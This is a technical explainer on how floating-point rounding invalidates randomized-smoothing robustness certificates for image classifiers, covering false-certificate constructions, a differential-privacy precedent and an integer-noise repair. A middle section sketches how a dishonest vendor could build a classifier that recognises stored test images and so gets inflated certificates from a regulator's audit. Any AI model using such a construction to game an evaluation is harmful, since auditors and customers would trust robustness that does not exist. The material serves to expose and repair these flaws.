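With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein report a certified radius of 3 and the correct class for all 1,000 images. Yet each image has an adversarial example within distance 1, and the same method finds all of them. The attacker lowers every colour value except the first by one level, so the noisy copies no longer fit any stored image. The third rule then decides the class, so the attacker also moves the first colour value by 240 levels, up for class 0 and down for class 1. The total change has length √(240² + 3071)/255, or 0.97. The noise on the first colour value is as large as the brightness range, so the vote is not unanimous, but the wrong class still gets at least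 two thirds of the votes that the third rule decides.

Some of the altered colour values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the result is not always a displayable image. The theorem still covers such inputs. Clipping the first value to this range would also leave it on the wrong side of the threshold.

Voráček and Hein checked this construction with only 100 noisy copies per image. A full run with 100,000 would have taken about a day on a 64-core machine. Their check did not itself produce certificates of radius 3, which require 99,900 wins out of 100,000. With 100 unanimous votes, the lower confidence bound is only 0.933 and the certified radius is 1.50. Even that radius is false, since the adversarial examples are 0.97 away. The full run would probably produce certificates of radius 3. If the test fails once in 10⁸ trials for each colour value, only about three noisy copies in 100,000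 would fail, and a radius of 3 allows 100 failures. The workshop paper stated the result for the entire test set of 10,000 images, and the later version narrowed it to 1,000 to save time.

Voráček and Hein produced false certificates with these classifiers in both single and double precision, but every calculation has to use the same precision. If a program converts the pixels from integers to fractions in single precision and does the rest in double precision, the stored numbers no longer match and the false certificates probably disappear.

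### Why the theorem does not apply

A smoothing certificate can use an input's noisy copies to draw conclusions about neighbouring inputs because their noisy copies overlap. Voráček and Hein measured how much of that overlap remains in floating point. For each colour value of at least 5/255, with σ = 1, they searched the values up to two levels away for the one with the least overlap. In every case, they found a neighbour to which adding noise could produce less than 99% of the original value's noisy versions.

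An overlap of 99% sounds harmless, but it applies to each colour value separately. Suppose half of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values are bright enough, and an attacker moves each of those 1,536 values to its worst neighbour. The chance that a noisy copy of the original could also be a noisy copy of the altered image is at most

0.99^1536 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷.

Among 100,000 noisy copies of the original, the chance that at least one could have come from the altered image is then about 2%. The two images are at most 0.31 apart, and in real arithmetic, two Gaussian distributions with σ = 1 centered that far apart share 88% of their probability. The theorem depends on this overlap. In floating point the distributions barely overlap, so without some assumption about the base classifier, the votes at one image give almost no information about the votes at the other.

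False certificates can arise because programs round the noise to a representable number before adding it to the input, then round the sum. The representable noise values are unevenly spaced, and each input shifts them by a different amount, so different inputs reach different sets of sums. If a program could draw exact Gaussian noise, add it exactly and round only the final sum, the rounding would count as part of the base classifier and the certificate would be valid.

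In the one-dimensional example, if the program rounded only the final sum, about 88% of the noisy copies of 210/255 would pass the test, instead of all of them. The radius would be about 0.59, shorter than the distance of 0.82 to the input 0, so there would be no contradiction.

A convenient fix would be to treat floating-point noise as nearly Gaussian and subtract a small allowance for the difference. The natural measure of that difference is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The correction for the tail that Box–Muller cuts off is such an allowance, but it covers only that tail.

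Rounding invalidates the argument. Chalkis, Katsamaki and Tonelli-Cueto (2022) point out in *On the Error of Random Sampling* that a finite-precision sampler can produce only a discrete distribution, whose total variation distance from any continuous distribution is 1, the largest possible value. An allowance that large leaves nothing to certify. The distance is 1 because the event "the value is a floating-point number" has probability 1 for the program's output but probability 0 for a true Gaussian variable, since a finite set of points has zero length.

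Chalkis and colleagues suggest adding a little continuous noise to each discrete value before measuring the distance. This measures a sampler's quality more usefully, but it doesn't make the certificate valid, because the base classifier still receives the discrete value. Voráček and Hein's repair avoids the comparison by drawing the noisy pixel values directly from a fixed grid.

### The precedent in differential privacy

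Voráček and Hein's idea comes from an attack on differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record by adding random noise to the true answers. A program satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set of possible outputs, the probability of an output in that set on one database is at most e^ε times the probability on any database that differs in one record. When ε is small, someone who sees the output can learn almost nothing about whether a particular person is in the data. Differential privacy inspired smoothing certificates, and both guarantees depend on neighbouring inputs producing overlapping noisy outputs.

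Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, explains the weakness with a simple case. If the true answer is a count and the noise is always an even number, the published answer is odd exactly when the true count is odd, however large the noise is. Floating-point noise leaves a similar pattern in the last binary digits.

The systems that Mironov studied generate Laplace noise by drawing a number u between 0 and 1, calculating λ ln u, where λ sets the scale of the noise, and choosing a random sign. Most libraries draw u from an evenly spaced grid, and the logarithm and the multiplication both round their results. Some double-precision numbers therefore occur several times as often as they should, and others never occur. Adding the noise to the true answer shifts these missing values, so the possible outputs depend on the true answer. If an output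 is possible for a true answer of 0 but impossible for 1, seeing it once rules out 1.

Outputs that reveal the true answer in this way are common. Mironov compared true answers of 0 and 1 for noise scales up to 3. A single output ruled out the wrong answer almost every time at small scales, and at least 35% of the time across the whole range. More noise does not solve the problem. With true counts of 100 and 101 and a noise scale of one million, ε is one millionth, which should make the two counts practically indistinguishable. A single output still ruled out the wrong count almost 40% of the time.

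Mironov turned this into a working attack on PINQ, a query system that was supposed to guarantee differential privacy. The attacker queries how many records begin with each possible character, discards the counts that the noisy answers rule out, and repeats until one count is left for each character. The attacker then does the same for longer prefixes that begin with the characters found. Mironov reconstructed a database of 18,000 records in fewer than 1,000 queries, with a total ε below one in a million. All four publicly available general-purpose systems had the same weakness.

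Two obvious repairs fail, for reasons that carry over to smoothing:

- Rounding the noise to a coarser grid, such as multiples of 2⁻³², works when the true answers lie on that grid. If two answers differ by 2⁻³³, their noisy versions have no value in common.
- Generating noise without gaps also fails, because the addition creates new ones. With a true answer of 0 and a noise scale of 1, about 20% of outputs fall between 0 and ½. At least half of those have digits that a true answer of 1 could never produce.

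Mironov's solution, the snapping mechanism, rounds the noisy answer to the nearest point of a coarse grid that does not depend on the input, and limits the range of the answers. Mironov proved that this mechanism is differentially private in floating point.

Mironov's main attack exploits gaps in the Laplace noise itself, whereas Voráček and Hein's classifiers rely only on the gaps created by adding the noise. Haney and colleagues used these same gaps to attack three privacy libraries: diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. All three had defences against Mironov's attack, and two generated noise without gaps, a repair Mironov had already shown to be inadequate. With a noise scale of 1, about 25% of outputs still revealed that the true answer was 0 and not 1. The developers acknowledged the problem in late 2021. SmartNoise Core and OpenDP required users to switch on the risky floating-point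 functions and warned them of the risk, but at least one tool built on these libraries switched the functions on by default without a warning.

Haney and colleagues' own method rounds only once. It starts with an interval of possible noisy answers and narrows it at random until everything left rounds to the same floating-point number. The distribution is centred on the true answer from the start, so the method doesn't need to add noise in a separate step. They implemented it for Laplace noise. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues found similar problems with Gaussian noise in *Are We There Yet?* (2021). Three of its four authors later wrote *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, about certified robustness.

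A privacy system publishes its noisy numbers, so anyone can examine the last digits, and even a system that honest people set up in the ordinary way is vulnerable. In smoothing, only the base classifier receives the noisy copies, so the rounding pattern can invalidate a certificate only if the classifier's answers depend on it.

### Ordinary networks and dishonest vendors

Trained networks' certificates do not seem to depend on this floating-point error. Voráček and Hein ran both the standard procedure and their repaired one on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using three sets of 110-layer networks and four noise levels. At the various radii they compared, the shares of images certified by the two procedures never differed by more than one percentage point, and sometimes the repaired procedure certified more. In one typical case, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.5, both certified 50.2%. The results on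 ImageNet were just as close.

This is expected because the first layer of an image network typically multiplies many colour values by weights and adds up the products, rounding as it goes, so the last digit of any one value is mostly lost. The special classifiers keep that digit because their builders chose operations to preserve it.

Proving that a given network ignores the last digits is much harder. One approach is to bound how much the network can magnify a small change in its input. For the deep networks commonly used for smoothing, multiplying the layers' bounds gives a factor between 10³⁰ and 10¹³⁰, according to Voráček and Hein, which is too large to be useful even for rounding errors of 10⁻⁸. The experiments are therefore good evidence that rounded addition rarely affects networks that weren't designed to exploit it, but they don't make the standard procedure sound.

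The danger is greater when the person who builds the classifier benefits from a false certificate. Voráček and Hein describe a company that must show a regulator how robust its classifier is, and knows the test images in advance or has obtained a leaked copy. They compare the company to the carmakers whose diesel engines detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. They expect robustness tests to become more common because the European Union's AI Act requires some robustness to attack in safety-critical uses.

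The company would combine an ordinary network with the classifier that stores the test set. For each image, the system first calculates the storing classifier's smoothed vote. On or very near a test image, the vote for class 1 is close to 0% or 100%. Anywhere else, the brightness rule decides, and the vote is between about 31% and 69%. The system uses the ordinary network when the vote is between 10% and 90%, and the storing classifier otherwise. Customers would therefore get a normal classifier, and the regulator would see perfect accuracy on the test set and very large certified radii.

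In this sketch, the switch depends on a smoothed vote, so it is outside the base classifier that the standard procedure requires. A simpler version would replace the brightness rule with the ordinary network. Noisy copies of a test image would then trigger the stored answer, and practically all other inputs would go to the ordinary network. The 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set take up about 31 megabytes at one byte per colour value, less than the weights of many neural networks.

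The fraud works only if the regulator uses exactly the images that the company has stored. On secret test images, the system would get only the radii of its ordinary network. The inflated radii would also disappear if a few hundred colour values in each known image were changed by one brightness level before certification, because the system could no longer link most of the noisy copies to the stored image.

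## Replacing Gaussian noise with exactly sampled integer noise

Rounded addition can void a certificate because the last digits of a noisy image can reveal which image it came from. The simplest repair is to remove those digits by rounding every noisy colour value coarsely before the network receives it. Voráček and Hein found this repair incomplete, but it leads directly to the one they recommend.

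### Rounding the noisy image

They treat the rounding error as a second attacker, who can move every colour value of every noisy copy by about 10⁻⁸, the size of a single-precision error. Suppose the program then rounds each value to a multiple of about 0.01. The second attacker can change the result only if the value lies within 10⁻⁸ of the boundary between two multiples, which happens for roughly one value in a million. A noisy copy is safe if none of its values lies that close to a boundary. The estimated share of safe copies is

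(1 − 10⁻⁶)^3072 ≈ 0.997

for CIFAR-10 and

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^150528 ≈ 0.86

for ImageNet.

All the other copies have to count as votes against the picked class, which lowers the radius even when the network picks the same class for every copy. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius would be about 2.7σ on CIFAR-10 and 1.1σ on ImageNet, instead of 3.81σ. Half precision is unworkable because its errors are around 10⁻⁴, so about one value in a hundred lies too close to a boundary, and practically every copy contains such a value.

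Coarse rounding also doesn't correct errors in the sampler. The theorem still assumes that the noise was Gaussian before rounding, and nobody knows the exact distribution of a library's Gaussian routine. Saad and Lee (2025), in *Random Variate Generation with Formal Guarantees*, explain that a computer can run through every case if a routine uses a single 32-bit random number, but Gaussian routines usually use two or more. For the Gaussian routines in the GNU Scientific Library, a standard C library, they could not determine the largest and smallest possible outputs. In a cursory look at NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, they found about 90 user-reported problems with random samplers, almost all of them numerical.

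Voráček and Hein have no example of an attack that exploits a Gaussian sampler, but they chose to guard against such an attack because Mironov had exploited a Laplace sampler.

### Noise on the pixel grid

The full repair never produces a Gaussian value. Let g be the function that rounds each colour value of a noisy image to the nearest whole brightness level and then clamps it to the range from −k to k + 255. Voráček and Hein make g the first step of the base classifier, before the network. The smoothing theorem still applies, as long as the noise is truly Gaussian and the addition is exact.

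No program can do those two things, but none has to, because rounding leaves each noisy colour value as one of a finite set of whole numbers. A program can calculate the probability of each number to as many digits as it needs. These probabilities make up the discretized normal distribution. If the program draws whole numbers with exactly these probabilities, the network's inputs have the same distribution as they would with perfect noise, exact addition and rounding. This also removes the gaps that the false certificates relied on, since the noisy copies of every image now come from the same set of whole numbers.

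For σ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 127.5 brightness levels. The noise rounds to zero when the Gaussian value is within half a level of zero, which has probability

Φ(0.5/127.5) − Φ(−0.5/127.5) ≈ 0.0031,

or about one in 320.

The noisy value depends on the original brightness, so it might seem that the program needs a separate list of probabilities for each of the 256 levels. One list is enough, because shifting the noise by a whole number of levels does not affect the rounding. For an original level x, Gaussian noise ε and any level a strictly inside the range,

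P(x + ε rounds to a) = P(a − ½ < x + ε < a + ½) = P(a − x − ½ < ε < a − x + ½),

and the last expression is the probability that ε alone rounds to a − x. (Values exactly halfway between two levels have probability zero.) The program can therefore draw rounded noise for a brightness of 0 and add x afterwards. The list can stop at −(k + 255) and k + 255, because noise beyond those points would push any brightness from 0 to 255 to the end of the range anyway.

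The procedure has two parts. Once for each σ, the program calculates the breakpoints between neighbouring noise levels,

B_i = 2⁶⁴ · Φ((i + ½)/(255σ)),

in high-precision arithmetic and rounds them down to integers. Then, for each colour value of each noisy copy, it does the following:

1. Draw a uniform random integer t from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1.
2. If t equals one of the rounded breakpoints, mark the whole copy as failed.
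3. Otherwise, find the smallest i whose breakpoint is greater than t. This i is the noise, in brightness levels.
4. Add i to the original brightness and clamp the sum to the range from −k to k + 255.

The network then classifies the copy, and a failed copy counts as a vote against the picked class. The confidence bound and the radius are computed as before.

With σ = 0.5, every t between about 9.195 × 10¹⁸ and 9.252 × 10¹⁸ gives zero noise. A draw of 12 × 10¹⁸ is 65.05% of the way through the range of t, which corresponds to 0.387 standard deviations, or 49.3 levels. This rounds to 49, so a brightness of 210 becomes 259. Noisy values above 255 or below 0 are normal. In their CIFAR-10 accuracy tests, Voráček and Hein clamped them to the range from −1,530 to 1,785. The choice of range cannot make a certificate false, because the clamping is part of the base classifier, but a narrow range could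 reduce accuracy.

### Draws that land on a breakpoint

Step 2 handles the one remaining approximation. An ideal sampler would start from a uniformly random real number between 0 and 1, with infinitely many binary digits, but t supplies only the first 64. These digits usually determine the noise level. They don't only when a breakpoint lies between t and t + 1, which is when t equals a rounded breakpoint. The program then can't determine which noise the ideal sampler would have produced, so it assumes the worst case.

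The count of votes for the picked class therefore never exceeds the count the ideal sampler would have given. A lower count gives a lower confidence bound, so the chance of overstating the true probability stays at or below α. The far tail also needs no special treatment, because noise levels too improbable for 64 bits to separate all have their breakpoints at the two ends of the range of t, where the program counts them as failures.

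Failures are extremely rare. Voráček and Hein derive a bound for ImageNet with k = 7.5 × 255:

- The number of breakpoints is 2k + 255 = 4,080, which is less than 2¹².
- Each draw therefore lands on a breakpoint with probability below 2¹² / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁵².
- A certificate with 100,000 noisy copies of 150,528 values needs about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ draws, which is less than 2³⁴.
- The chance of even one failure in the whole certificate is below 2³⁴ × 2⁻⁵² = 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000.

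With 32-bit integers, about 13% of ImageNet copies would contain a failure, and the largest possible radius would again be about 1.1σ.

The breakpoints must be correct to the last integer digit. Voráček and Hein computed them with SymPy, a Python library for symbolic and arbitrary-precision mathematics, in four to six minutes on one processor core. A more cautious program could also count the integers just above and below each breakpoint as failures. An error of one unit in a breakpoint would then be harmless, and the chance of a failure would still be about one in 87,000.

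The procedure's only other assumption is that its random bits are fair. Any weakness in the generator therefore affects the sampled noise, and Voráček and Hein assumed that PyTorch's integer generator was good enough.

### Accuracy and speed

With σ = 0.5, the rounding moves a colour value by at most half a level, while the noise moves it by 127.5 levels on a typical draw, so an ordinary network should hardly notice. Besides the CIFAR-10 comparison, Voráček and Hein tested 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 noisy copies each. These are some of the shares certified with the correct class for one of their two sets of networks:

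| σ | Radius | Standard procedure | Integer noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 38.9% | 39.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 33.7% | 33.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 21.1% | 21.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the results differed most at σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.5, where the standard procedure scored 19.4% and integer noise scored 20.4%. This difference is probably due to chance, because that run used 10,000 votes, and a radius of 1.5 then allows at most three votes for other classes. One or two unlucky draws can therefore decide whether an image passes.

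The running time depends on how often the program draws new noise. Voráček and Hein measured these times per image on one Tesla V100 graphics processor:

| Procedure | CIFAR-10, 100,000 copies | ImageNet, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Integer noise, each batch run on all images before the next is drawn | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |
| Integer noise, stored in files and reloaded for every image | 10.47 s | 12.36 s |
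| Integer noise, drawn afresh for every image | 31.70 s | 129 s |

Sampling fresh noise triples the running time on CIFAR-10 and multiplies it by 15 on ImageNet, because the program looks up every colour value in the list of breakpoints. On CIFAR-10, the extra time corresponds to about 14 million values per second. A faster search would help, and Voráček and Hein regard the slowdown as a matter of implementation. In the meantime, the sound procedure adds almost no time when the noise is reused across a whole test set. A service that certifies single images as they arrive can't save time this way unless it keeps a stored set of noise.

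### Why the images can share noise

For a fixed classifier and image, the probability that a random noise set leads to an overstated radius is at most α. This bound still holds if the program reuses the noise set on other images, because their votes do not enter this image's count. Reuse therefore does not raise the limit on the expected number of failures, although it can make failures cluster.

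Someone who needs all the certificates to hold at once can divide α by the number of images, because the chance that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their individual failure chances, even if the failures depend on one another. To keep that chance at or below 0.001 for 500 images, each image gets α = 0.000002, which lowers the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

Sharing the noise requires that nobody chooses the classifier or the images after seeing it. A vendor who knew the stored noise could build a base classifier that returns the desired class only when one of those 100,000 arrays has been added to a test image. The vote would be unanimous and the radius 3.81σ, although the probability of that class under fresh noise could be close to zero. An auditor should therefore draw the noise after receiving the classifier and keep it secret until the certification is finished.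 A service that keeps one stored set for years has the same problem, because its users may learn something about the noise from its answers and choose their images accordingly.

### Inputs that are not whole numbers

The single list of breakpoints works because the original brightness levels lie on the grid the program rounds to. If the image has steps of 1/255 but the program rounds to steps of 1/256, the list becomes 256 times as long. Sensor readings and other real-valued inputs may lie anywhere, and Voráček and Hein suggest two ways to handle them.

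One option is to calculate separate breakpoints for every input value. This gives the largest radius that the theorem allows, but at four minutes per list of breakpoints, an input with 3,072 different values would take more than a week on one core. A grid with two levels needs one breakpoint per value, but the network receives each value only as high or low.

The other way is to round the input x to a nearby grid point x′, certify x′ with radius r, and report r − ‖x − x′‖ for x. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1,000, each value moves by at most 1/2,000, so the whole input moves by at most

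√3072 / 2000 ≈ 0.028.

The radius at x′ may also be up to 0.028 smaller than at x, so the total loss is at most 0.055. (Voráček and Hein give 0.055 as the distance between x and x′, but their formula gives half that.) The loss shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

If the deployed program also rounds every input before smoothing it, an attacker's altered input can move by up to 0.028 too. The certificate must allow for both movements, so the safe radius for x is r − 0.055.

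### Smoothing with integer-only networks

Integer noise had been used in smoothing before, to suit the many phones and embedded chips that run networks whose weights and calculations use only 8-bit integers. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) designed a smoothing method for such devices in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*. On a desktop processor, it certified a CIFAR-10 image in 55.8 seconds, compared with 194.4 seconds for ordinary smoothing of the full-precision network, and certified similar shares of images.

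Lin and colleagues use noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, in which the probability of each integer a is proportional to the height of the bell curve there, e^(−a²/2σ²). The similar discretized normal distribution instead uses the area under the curve across each grid step. Rounding true Gaussian noise produces the discretized distribution, so the existing theorem covers that distribution but not the discrete Gaussian. They therefore needed a new theorem, and they replaced Φ⁻¹ in the formula for the radius with the inverse for discrete Gaussian noise.

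Voráček and Hein object that the discrete inverse takes only whole-number values, so with σ = 1 the certified radius must also be a whole number, even though the change (1, 1, 0, …) has length √2. They also could not verify the proof. With σ = 1, the probabilities 0.95 and 0.99 both have the discrete inverse 2 and therefore define the same set of noisy inputs, but the proof assigns this set a probability of 0.95 in one case and 0.99 in the other.

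A small example shows that the faulty step can produce a false certificate. Let σ = 1 and let the input be four zeros. The classifier returns class A if the first three noisy values add up to at most 2, or if they add up to 3 and the fourth value is negative. It returns A for 94.4% of the noisy copies. A discrete Gaussian value is at most 1 with probability 0.941 and at most 2 with probability 0.995. The smallest value whose cumulative probability reaches 0.944 is therefore 2, so the theorem gives a radius of 2. But if an attacker adds 1 to each of the first three values, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73, the classifier returns A for only 45.4% of the noisy copies. Lin and colleagues' pseudocode uses the ordinary Φ⁻¹, which would give a radius of 1.59 and no contradiction here, but their theorem does not cover that formula. They do not appear to have published a reply to the objections.

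Lin and colleagues considered storing rounded Gaussian noise in advance, but decided against it because they thought the rounding error would be hard to account for in a proof. The proof doesn't have to account for it if the rounding is part of the base classifier. Voráček and Hein's noise consists of integers, and looking it up, adding it and clamping the sum are all integer operations, so it should work on the same devices with the original theorem. It might also be faster to produce, since Lin and colleagues needed more than three minutes to draw exact discrete Gaussian noise for one batch of CIFAR-10 images. If the batch held 256 images, as in their training runs, they drew fewer than 4,400 values per second.

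### Smoothing without random sampling

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ_1 Certified Robustness*, removed the random sampling. Their certificates measure L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the colour values.

Instead of adding noise, the method gives each colour value a threshold halfway between two brightness levels and passes the network only the threshold and which side of it the value lies on. If the threshold is above 255, the network receives a fixed code meaning "no information". All the thresholds in an image come from a single number plus a fixed offset for each position, wrapping around at the top of the range. At the highest noise setting tested, that number has 3,091 possible values, so the program can run the network on all of them and count the votes exactly.

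If an attacker changes one colour value by one level, the threshold lies between the old and new values in exactly one of the 3,091 runs, and the network receives the same input in all the others. Each level of change can therefore switch at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. A lead of 2,000 votes thus certifies the result against any total change of less than 1,000 levels.

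This certificate needs no Gaussian sampler, confidence bound or failure probability, and the program can calculate the radius with whole numbers. Rounding cannot reveal the original brightness, because the network's input depends on that brightness only through a comparison with the threshold. At the highest noise setting, the method took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, while randomized smoothing with uniform noise took 13.44 seconds. At an L1 radius of 4, it certified 36% of the test images, compared with 27% for the randomized method.

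The method certifies L1 distance, which gives only a weak L2 guarantee. An L1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an L2 radius of only 4/√3072, or about 0.07, because an attacker can spread a small L2 change over all 3072 colour values. The trick also doesn't work with added noise. In a two-value example from Levine and Feizi, the program adds the same random number to both values, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. A classifier that looks only at this difference can therefore give (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4) opposite answers every time, although uniform smoothing with independent noise would guarantee that their vote shares differ by at most 0.4. Levine and Feizi left the extension to other norms as an open question. A deterministic L2 method existed at the time, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of input values.

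### Exact samplers and adoption

Research on exact sampling has continued outside robustness. Saad and Lee's method starts from a program that calculates a cumulative distribution function, the probability that a value is at most x. It then draws random bits one at a time until only one floating-point number is possible. The output follows the program's distribution exactly, and the method uses the fewest random bits possible on average. It needs 25 bits per Gaussian value, compared with about 163 for the GNU Scientific Library's sampler, but it is slower, producing 233,000 values per second against the library's 755,000.

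"Exact" here means that the samples follow the distribution defined by the program, which may be a rounded version of the Gaussian. With a single-precision function from the GNU library, for instance, the largest possible value is 5.42 standard deviations above the mean, while the smallest is 14.17 below it. Saad and Lee fix this asymmetry by combining two functions, one for each tail, but the probabilities are still rounded. Adding such floating-point noise to an image would also still leave gaps between the possible sums.

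The method would be more useful for drawing integer noise from a carefully calculated list of breakpoints. With σ = 0.5, an optimal sampler needs no more than about 11 random bits per colour value on average, instead of 64. Random bits are easy to generate, though, and speed matters more. At 233,000 values per second, generating the noise for one CIFAR-10 certificate would take 22 minutes, while Voráček and Hein's simple lookup on a graphics processor takes about 22 seconds.

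Voráček and Hein presented the sound procedure at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023. Adopting it takes little work, since they changed only two lines of an existing smoothing program and added one class, but there is little sign that others have adopted it. As of March 2025, when a software index last checked, the original public code for *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* had not changed since May 2019. The certification algorithm that Khilji and colleagues published in September 2026 still calls for independent draws from a true Gaussian.

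## Preprocessing, batching and rounding inside the network

When the network processes a noisy copy, the computer performs millions of multiplications and additions and rounds nearly all the results. This rounding does not invalidate a smoothing certificate, because the theorem covers any base classifier, including one that rounds. The votes come from the network as run, with rounding, and the certificate applies to that network, not to an ideal one with the same weights and no rounding, which might answer differently.

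With integer noise, the base classifier also includes the conversion of the noisy brightness levels to floating-point numbers. Half precision stores every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, which covers the range from −1,530 to 1,785 that Voráček and Hein used. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, is exact only up to 256 and rounds some levels beyond that to the same value. This may reduce accuracy, but it can't make a certificate false.

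The base classifier may also be random, such as a network that switches off randomly chosen units at each call. If q(z) is the probability that the network returns class A on the input z, then p is the average of q over the noisy copies. The worst-case argument works for q as it does for a function that takes only the values 0 and 1.

But ordinary code can easily violate two of the proof's conditions. Each vote must depend only on its own noisy copy and on fresh randomness, and the deployed classifier must be the one that produced the votes.

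### Votes that affect one another

Many image networks use batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation. In evaluation mode, both numbers are constants from training. In training mode, the layer calculates them from the current batch, so each vote depends on the other copies in the batch. New PyTorch models start in training mode and stay in it until the programmer calls `model.eval()`.

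The mistake has odd effects in certification, where a batch usually contains noisy copies of a single image. If the first layer is fully connected, a feature with weights w has the value w·(x + ε_i) on copy i. Subtracting the batch mean leaves

w·(ε_i − ε̄),

where ε̄ is the average noise in the batch. The image x has vanished, so every image gets the same distribution of votes, and the accuracy drops to chance. Anyone would notice that.

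The error is harder to notice in a convolutional network. The batch mean is taken over all positions in the image as well as all copies, so subtracting it removes only the average level of each feature, and the network may still recognise most images. But a uniform change in brightness no longer affects the votes, except through effects near the image's edges. The deployed network does react to such a change because it uses stored constants, so the certificate does not apply to it.

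In the worst case, a batch statistic determines every vote in the batch. Running 100,000 copies in batches of 1,000 then provides only as much information as 100 independent votes. If the votes are unanimous, the program reports a radius of 3.81σ, but they support only 1.50σ.

Training mode also updates the stored averages at every call, so the network changes during the certification run. Voráček and Hein describe an extreme case, a function that switches from 0 to 1 after a million calls. One certificate takes 100,100 calls, so the first nine images would get class 0 with the largest possible radius, and soon every input would get class 1. More ordinary models can also depend on earlier calls, for example if they cache predictions or adapt to recent inputs.

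### The same image in a different batch

Even in evaluation mode, a network's output can depend on the batch, because a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, since each addition rounds back down, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor splits long sums into groups that it adds in parallel, and the grouping depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out the operation. Each kernel is deterministic, but the software may choose different kernels for different batch sizes. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) explains that a matrix multiplication can therefore give different bits for the same vector alone and in a batch.

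Most research on this problem concerns language models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments in which the batch size, the number and type of graphics processors, and the choice between bfloat16 and single precision changed the answers and accuracy of reasoning models, even though the models always chose the most probable next token. Language models magnify small differences because one changed token affects everything after it. An image classifier gives a single answer, so a difference in the last digits matters only when two classes are nearly tied. For ordinary networks, the effect on smoothing is probably tiny.

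*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) calls a kernel batch-invariant if it gives an input exactly the same output, bit for bit, whatever the batch size, the other inputs in the batch and the input's position. Engineers can achieve this by fixing the order of the additions, which reduces matrix multiplication speed by about 20% according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees repeatable results only for one release on one platform, so it is no substitute. According to *Detent* (2026), fixing the order inside each kernel is not enough if the software still chooses the kernel based on the batch. Even with batch-invariant kernels, results are identical only while the model, software and device stay the same, as *DiFR* (2025) notes.

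A smoothing program controls its own batches, so it needs only a weaker property. *CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel position-invariant if, at a fixed batch size, an input's output does not depend on its position or on the other inputs. *CoRun* pads batches to repeatable sizes so that it can use faster kernels with this property. A smoothing program could likewise run all its estimation batches at one size and pad the last one with dummy images. It can run the 100 selection copies at any batch size, because the proof holds however the program picks the class.

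The deployed system then has to use the same batch size, kernels and hardware as the certification run. If it can't, the program can certify both configurations together. It runs every noisy copy through both and counts a vote for the picked class only when both return it. The probability that both return the class cannot exceed the probability that each one does individually, so a lower confidence bound on the joint probability is valid for each configuration. This doubles the computing time but reduces the radius only if the two disagree. If both return the picked class for all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the radius is still 3.81σ. With ten disagreements, it falls to 3.49σ.

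The same method works for a change of precision. A certificate from a single-precision network does not cover the half-precision version that runs on a phone, or a version with weights compressed to 8 bits. Each is a different base classifier and may disagree with the single-precision network on far more than ten copies.

### Noise on the wrong side of preprocessing

Image networks usually expect standardized inputs. The program subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation, often around 0.25. If it adds the smoothing noise after this division, the certified radius is in standardized units. A change δ in the image has become δ/0.25 = 4δ by the time the noise is added, so a reported radius of 0.5 covers only changes with

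4‖δ‖ < 0.5, or ‖δ‖ < 0.125.

The certificate covers a change of about 32 brightness levels in a single colour value, but a reader would think it covers 128.

The bug is tempting to overlook because it improves the reported results. Noise with σ = 0.5 after the division is the same as noise with σ = 0.125 in the original image, which is much easier for a network to tolerate. With σ = 0.12, one set of CIFAR-10 networks that Voráček and Hein tested certified 85% of images at a radius of 0.1 and 78% at 0.25. A program with the bug would report a true radius of 0.125 as 0.5, and so would claim a certified accuracy of over 80% at 0.5. With the noise in the right place, the best network in the same set certified 60% at that radius.

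Standardization often divides each colour channel by a different constant. If the noise is added after this step, the certified region is an ellipsoid in pixel units, and the radius of the largest ball inside it is the reported radius times the smallest constant. The usual ImageNet constants are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so a reported radius of 0.5 guarantees a radius of only 0.112 in pixel units. Making standardization the first layer of the base classifier and adding the noise before it avoids the problem.

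Processing applied after the noise does not void a certificate if the deployed system applies the same processing. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* tested the effect of clipping noisy waveforms to the range from −1 to 1. At σ = 0.0025, clipping reduced the share of recordings that the smoothed classifier labeled correctly with a positive certified radius from 92.25% to 80.05% for spoken keywords, and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. The certificates computed with clipping are valid only for the classifier that includes it.

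The paper also reports that the total change to the waveform was 231 to 272 times as large as the noise. The change was this large because the clipping mostly cut into the recordings. The signal-to-noise figures imply that the waveforms had a root-mean-square (RMS) value of 1, so their peaks extended well beyond the limits. The paper's summary describes the clipping as changing the set of certified perturbations, but its derivation shows that the set stays the same and the classifier changes.

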